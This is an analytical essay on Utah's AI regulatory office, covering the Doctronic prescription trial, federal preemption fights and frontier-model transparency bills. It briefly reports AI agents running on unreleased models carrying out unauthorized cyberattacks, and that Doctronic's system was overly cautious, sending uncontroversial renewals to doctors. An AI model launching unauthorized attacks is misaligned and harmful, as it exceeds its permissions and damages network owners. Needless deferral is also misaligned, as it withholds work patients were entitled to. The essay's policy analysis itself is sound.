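Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* reports that Doctronic's founders told their critics "the status quo is the biggest risk". About 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed, according to an estimate that the office also cites. Co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting prescriptions filled. If he is right, easier renewals could save many lives, but the trial has not yet measured whether Doctronic's patients take their medicines more reliably.

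Boyd told the Inquirer in July that the system had so far been overly cautious, often sending uncontroversial decisions to doctors. The results partly support him. In every 100 requests, physicians thought about 9 referrals were unnecessary, but they also held back about 6 renewals that the software would have approved. A bad renewal is the more serious error because it can injure someone, whereas an unnecessary referral wastes time.

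Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more requests. This might help patients, but the agreement rates from the first five months would then apply to an older version of the software. The office said in its data sheet that it was not rushing to make the software less cautious.

### Favoritism and scale

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) supports the Doctronic trial but criticizes giving regulatory relief to one company at a time, because this risks preferential treatment and the paperwork makes it hard to extend to many companies. The foundation accepts this approach for early trials. Once data arrive, it wants the state to offer relief to any company that meets a performance benchmark.

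Both criticisms look fair. In his slides, Boyd asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, a heavy load for such a small office. The terms also vary between companies. Legion has to exceed 98% agreement in its first phase, while Nolla Health needs 95% and no serious adverse events, according to ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026). Doctronic's contract has no such number. A shared benchmark would make favoritism easier to spot, though the varying terms don't show favoritism, since the drugs differ and the office may have got better at writing contracts.

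### Where the trial stands

Doctronic was still in phase one of the trial in August 2026. Its contract was due to end in October, and according to the office's FAQ, the office would have to decide whether to continue the trial. Unless the trial advanced in its last weeks, its first term tested only a system in which a physician approved every prescription renewal.

The office has meanwhile authorized a riskier task in Nolla's acne pilot, where AI issues initial prescriptions. The office says starting a treatment carries more clinical responsibility than a refill. Boyd called the pilot "a significant step forward" in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The safeguards are tighter than Doctronic's original ones. For example, Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and physicians then go back to reviewing every prescription.

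No permanent rule has followed yet. On November 24, the office and Representative Dave Shallenberger posted draft language for the 2027 legislative session, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft distinguishes software that only assists a clinician, software that acts under an approved protocol before a clinician reviews the case, and software that diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. It would hold the company responsible as a health care provider and give it no protection from malpractice claims.

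The malpractice provision addresses the problem the office found in Doctronic's terms of service. The office has much less evidence for rules on autonomous prescribing, because all its published results come from renewals that a physician checked first.

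## What should states decide, and what should Congress decide?

Boyd expected states to make most AI policy because he didn't expect Congress to. In July 2024 he told Fierce Healthcare that Congress would be "incredibly slow moving" on AI, if it accomplished anything at all. He accepted that the federal government might eventually resolve some questions, but he called the states "the laboratories of democracy", where people can try things out quickly. He was speaking about ten months before the House of Representatives voted to stop states from enforcing AI laws, so he wasn't responding to that proposal.

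Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis described this idea in a 1932 dissent, writing that a single state could try a new policy without risk to the rest of the country. The country learns from such trials only if states try different policies, somebody measures the results, and other states copy what worked.

States regulate AI differently. In 2025, 38 of them adopted more than 100 AI laws, according to McDermott's *White House executive order moves to restrict state AI legislation*. Illinois passed a law in August 2025 that bars AI from providing therapy on its own, while Utah permits chatbots that come close to therapy. Comparing the two states could show whether a ban protects people or, as Boyd and de Lacy fear, pushes them toward general-purpose chatbots, but only if someone collects the same figures in both.

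Boyd wants his trials to produce measurements. He described the trials to a meeting of western state legislators in autumn 2025, and the organizers' summary calls the arrangement a "feedback loop" between innovation and regulation (CSG West, 2025).

Utah's approach was copied before anyone had tried it, though. By late November 2024, it had already inspired model legislation, according to an article listed on the Utah Department of Commerce's *News and Media* page. The office did not announce its first mitigation agreement until a few days later.

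### The federal moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban would have hindered enforcement of both existing and new state AI laws, Government Technology reported. The Senate's version dropped the outright ban. Instead, it made $500 million in AI infrastructure grants conditional on states pausing enforcement of their AI laws, according to the Deseret News.

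The argument for a moratorium is that fifty sets of rules are worse than one. A company that offers the same chatbot nationwide has to follow every state's rules on disclosure, data and safety. If the rules conflict, it has to build different versions or design the product for the strictest state. Large companies can afford lawyers to handle this more easily than startups can. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, argued for a single national policy at a House hearing in September 2025. He said small-business innovation, economic growth and national security depended on getting that policy right.

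This argument is strongest for products that are the same everywhere and weaker for most of what Boyd's office does. States already license doctors and therapists separately, so a company whose software does their work faces many sets of licensing rules even if no state passes an AI law. A mitigation agreement relaxes Utah's own rules, so it doesn't add to the burden on a company in Ohio.

The moratorium would have hurt the last step of Boyd's method, which is turning what a trial finds into law. Utah could probably have kept running trials, but it might not have been able to enforce its mental health chatbot law (HB 452) or any later AI law based on a trial's findings. States would have had much less reason to run trials if they couldn't act on the results.

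Dozens of Utah legislators signed a letter against the moratorium, KSL NewsRadio reported. In the station's *As federal government seeks AI moratorium, Utah offers alternative model* (2025), Busse said the state wanted to balance innovation with consumer protection. Cox and 16 other Republican governors also objected, in a letter published by the RGA, the Republican governors' association, that cited Utah's disclosure rules as a commonsense reform Congress should support.

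Cox hoped the final bill would block state rules that would hold AI back but leave room for "smart" rules like Utah's, according to KSL's *How Trump's 'big beautiful bill' could wreck Utah's groundbreaking AI laws*. This position is hard to reconcile with the idea of states as laboratories, because Congress would have to know which rules were smart before anyone had tested them. Cox also said that several House members had told his team they didn't know about the moratorium when they voted for the bill.

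On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Marshall, Elliott and Wood, 2025, *New Laws Show How States Are Checking AI Developers*).

Boyd does not appear to have taken a public position on the moratorium. That May, Government Technology described the proposal in an article on his office but didn't quote him on it. Two weeks after the Senate vote, he discussed state AI regulation on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier, Madison and Boyd, 2025), but the published summary doesn't mention the moratorium. When western legislators discussed it that autumn, the reported criticism came from Paul Cutler, a Utah representative. Boyd told the same meeting that if they wished they had been more proactive about social media, "this is the thing to be proactive about". His remark supports acting early but doesn't show how much he thinks Congress should do.

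### The executive order

The next attempt at preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, came in the annual defense bill. Twelve Republican legislators from Utah urged Congress to reject it (KPCW, 2025). Members of Congress who opposed preemption cited HB 452 in a letter (Matsui, 2025). Congress left preemption out of that bill too.

President Trump then turned to an executive order, signed on December 11, 2025. Three days earlier, he had written, "There must be only One Rulebook", according to LexisNexis' *Will Trump’s Executive Order Stifle State Efforts to Regulate AI?* (2025). The order created the Justice Department task force and called for a federal law that would displace state AI laws more broadly, with exceptions for child safety, data centers and state governments' own use of AI.

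An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself. The task force has to persuade a court, or Congress has to act. Gibson Dunn's *President Trump’s Latest Executive Order on AI Seeks to Preempt State Laws* (2025) therefore advised companies to assume that states would keep passing and enforcing AI laws. Six months later, states were regulating AI more and more, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

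The order could still have threatened Boyd's office. Ropes & Gray's *Trump Attempts to Preempt State AI Regulation Through Executive Order* (2025) listed Utah's AI Policy Act, which created the office, and Colorado's Act among the possible targets. But Utah's Senate majority leader, Kirk Cullimore, believed the order would not interfere with the state's plans to govern how AI interacts with consumers, according to Cabrera's *What Utah leaders say about Trump’s preemption on AI state regulations* (2025). By January, Senate leaders were saying the White House had "backed away" from suing over Utah's approach, as KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?* reported.

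### HB 286 and the line between use and development

HB 286, Representative Doug Fiefia's transparency bill, showed how much AI regulation the White House would accept from Utah. The bill would have required developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, to publish safety and child-protection plans and summaries of their risk assessments. It would also have protected whistleblowers. As introduced, it required developers to report safety incidents to Boyd's office and set fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

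The bill passed a House committee unanimously, according to PYMNTS, a business news site, but later failed. In a letter dated February 12, 2026, the White House had told Cullimore that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The law firm Mintz (2026) noted that the administration was opposing a bill framed around child safety even though the December order had hinted at an exemption for such laws.

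Cullimore had his own objection to HB 286. He said that Utah had always tried to have a "super light touch" on the development of AI, and that the bill could influence how companies build future models instead of dealing with the effects of existing ones. HB 452 and the mitigation agreements deal with particular uses of AI, which a state can see and regulate within its borders, but a rule about how a company develops a model affects its users in every state.

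But HB 286 mainly required companies to write down and publish what they were doing. Fiefia said competition had made safety an afterthought, so companies needed something to hold them to their own protocols. Kevin Frazier, who hosted Boyd on the Lawfare podcast and is a senior fellow at the Abundance Institute, replied that AI companies already respond quickly to market forces. That may be true when a chatbot upsets its customers, but market forces do much less about a danger inside a model that no customer has used.

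More than 90% of Utah voters supported each part of the bill in a January poll, though two groups that campaign on AI safety, Secure AI Project and Encode AI, commissioned the poll.

Boyd does not appear to have said publicly whether he supported HB 286, even though it would have given his office a new job. KSL noted that the bill came from Fiefia, separately from the state's own AI initiative. Boyd's silence therefore isn't evidence that he opposed it.

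### The September 2026 hearing

Seven months after the White House letter, Boyd himself suggested two similar measures, capability reports and whistleblower protection. He did so at the hearing on September 15, 2026, where he also advised against an extinction plan. AI agents running on unreleased models had recently carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, and legislators wanted to know how worried they should be.

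Boyd said it was "not unreasonable" to think that AI systems "way, way more capable than humans" would be dangerous, KSL reported. But he thought the danger was probably far enough off that nobody yet knew what to do about it. For now, his office was only watching the issue. He said transparency was the best way to monitor the models involved in the attacks because they weren't public.

Representative Ken Ivory thought this was too relaxed. He had been listening to podcasts about existential risk at three in the morning, and he asked Boyd to ease his concerns. State Senator Dan McCay feared instead that too much oversight would let Chinese labs overtake American ones. He also doubted that the government would make things better and noted that companies already face legal consequences if their technology causes harm.

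McCay's point about existing law is close to what Boyd said in 2024 about job discrimination. It works less well here because a lawsuit comes after the harm, and nobody can sue over an incident that a company has kept secret. A duty to report incidents would make existing law easier to use.

Boyd's advice against an extinction plan seems reasonable, since Utah could do little alone about that danger. His own reason is weaker. He said the necessary capabilities did not exist yet, but he also said no one knew whether companies had disclosed all the problems. If the most capable models are private, a state official can't be confident about what they can do. Watching and waiting only makes sense if officials can get that information, so the reporting rules are more urgent than Boyd made them sound.

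### Can local trials teach a state about unreleased models?

Utah's mitigation agreements provide very little direct information about how labs train and test AI models, because a company seeks an agreement only when a Utah rule may block its plans. A lab that trains and tests a model on its own computers doesn't need a Utah license, so it has no reason to apply, and the state's AI policy office has no relief to offer in return for data.

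The harms are also different. In the Doctronic prescription trial, a mistake affects one patient, a physician may catch it, and the state can end the trial. An AI agent that breaks into a computer network can do damage across the country before anyone in Utah hears about it. Brandeis's argument assumed that one state's failed experiment wouldn't harm the others, which isn't true of a dangerous frontier model. A state also can't learn about catastrophes by waiting to see how often they happen.

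Trials of public products could still help indirectly. If a company tested an AI agent in Utah, the office could learn how often the agent ignored instructions and whether the people supervising it noticed. Some of the findings might apply to stronger systems, but the labs would already be working on newer models by the time the office had its results.

A state therefore has to rely on what companies and their employees disclose about unreleased models. Mandatory reporting fits Boyd's general approach because it lets a state learn before writing stricter rules. But the law would have to define which capabilities and incidents must be reported, usually only the company would know about them, and Boyd's small staff would have to judge technical reports from some of the world's most advanced labs. Whistleblowers could help, but most of the leading American labs are in California, and a Utah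 law might not protect people who work there.

Utah would also be joining other states. California's SB 53, for example, already requires AI companies to disclose safety testing, according to CSG West. If Utah asked for the same documents, companies would spend little to comply, but Utah might not learn much beyond what California had already made public. A federal law could cover all labs and protect all their employees.

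### What Congress might do

Cox asked for such a law in an open letter on September 14, the day before the hearing. According to KSL's *Utah governor calls on Congress to create 'framework' for AI safety*, he called for mandatory reporting of safety incidents, protection for employees who raise concerns, independent evaluations of the most advanced models, and a ban on selling necessary components to China. Boyd had put two similar ideas to state legislators, but he didn't say in the reported testimony whether Congress should handle them instead.

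Less than a year earlier, Cox had told technology executives that the federal government should not interfere with states' efforts to set limits on AI. The two positions are compatible if Congress governs the development of frontier models and states govern how people use AI in medicine, therapy and other local services. That division fits his letter, which asked specifically for a framework on frontier AI.

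The Great American AI Act comes close to what Boyd wanted. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft in June 2026. It would require transparency and incident reports from frontier developers, protect whistleblowers and set up independent organizations to verify safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In return, it would preempt state AI laws for three years.

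Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, calls the proposal the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but thinks its "sweeping preemption" would make it do more harm than good as written. The effect on Utah depends mainly on how broad the preemption clause is. A clause limited to model development would not affect Boyd's work, but a broader one could stop Utah from enforcing rules on therapy chatbots or software that prescribes medication.

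Congress could also copy Utah's sandbox. Mike Kennedy, a Utah Republican in the House, has a plan for a federal one, and Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced his SANDBOX Act in September 2025 to let companies apply for temporary waivers of federal rules. Utah's agreements can't relax federal law, so a federal sandbox could fill that gap. But like Utah's, it would do little about unreleased models, because a lab that needs no waiver has no reason to take part.

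In September, Congress had dozens of AI proposals, but nearly all had stalled (Mondeaux, 2026, *Companies warn AI needs to be reined in*). Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax". Senate Majority Leader John Thune was open to "light touch" regulation, and Utah Senator John Curtis wanted swift hearings with AI executives. On September 24, the attorneys general of 23 states asked Congress for "comprehensive federal regulation and safety protocols" (Lund, 2026, *23 states urge Congress to regulate AI*). Four days later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that only a measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the November elections.

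Democrats' gains in those elections may change this. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to remain but thinks a federal standard is now possible. Boyd's 2024 prediction that Congress would be slow has been correct so far.
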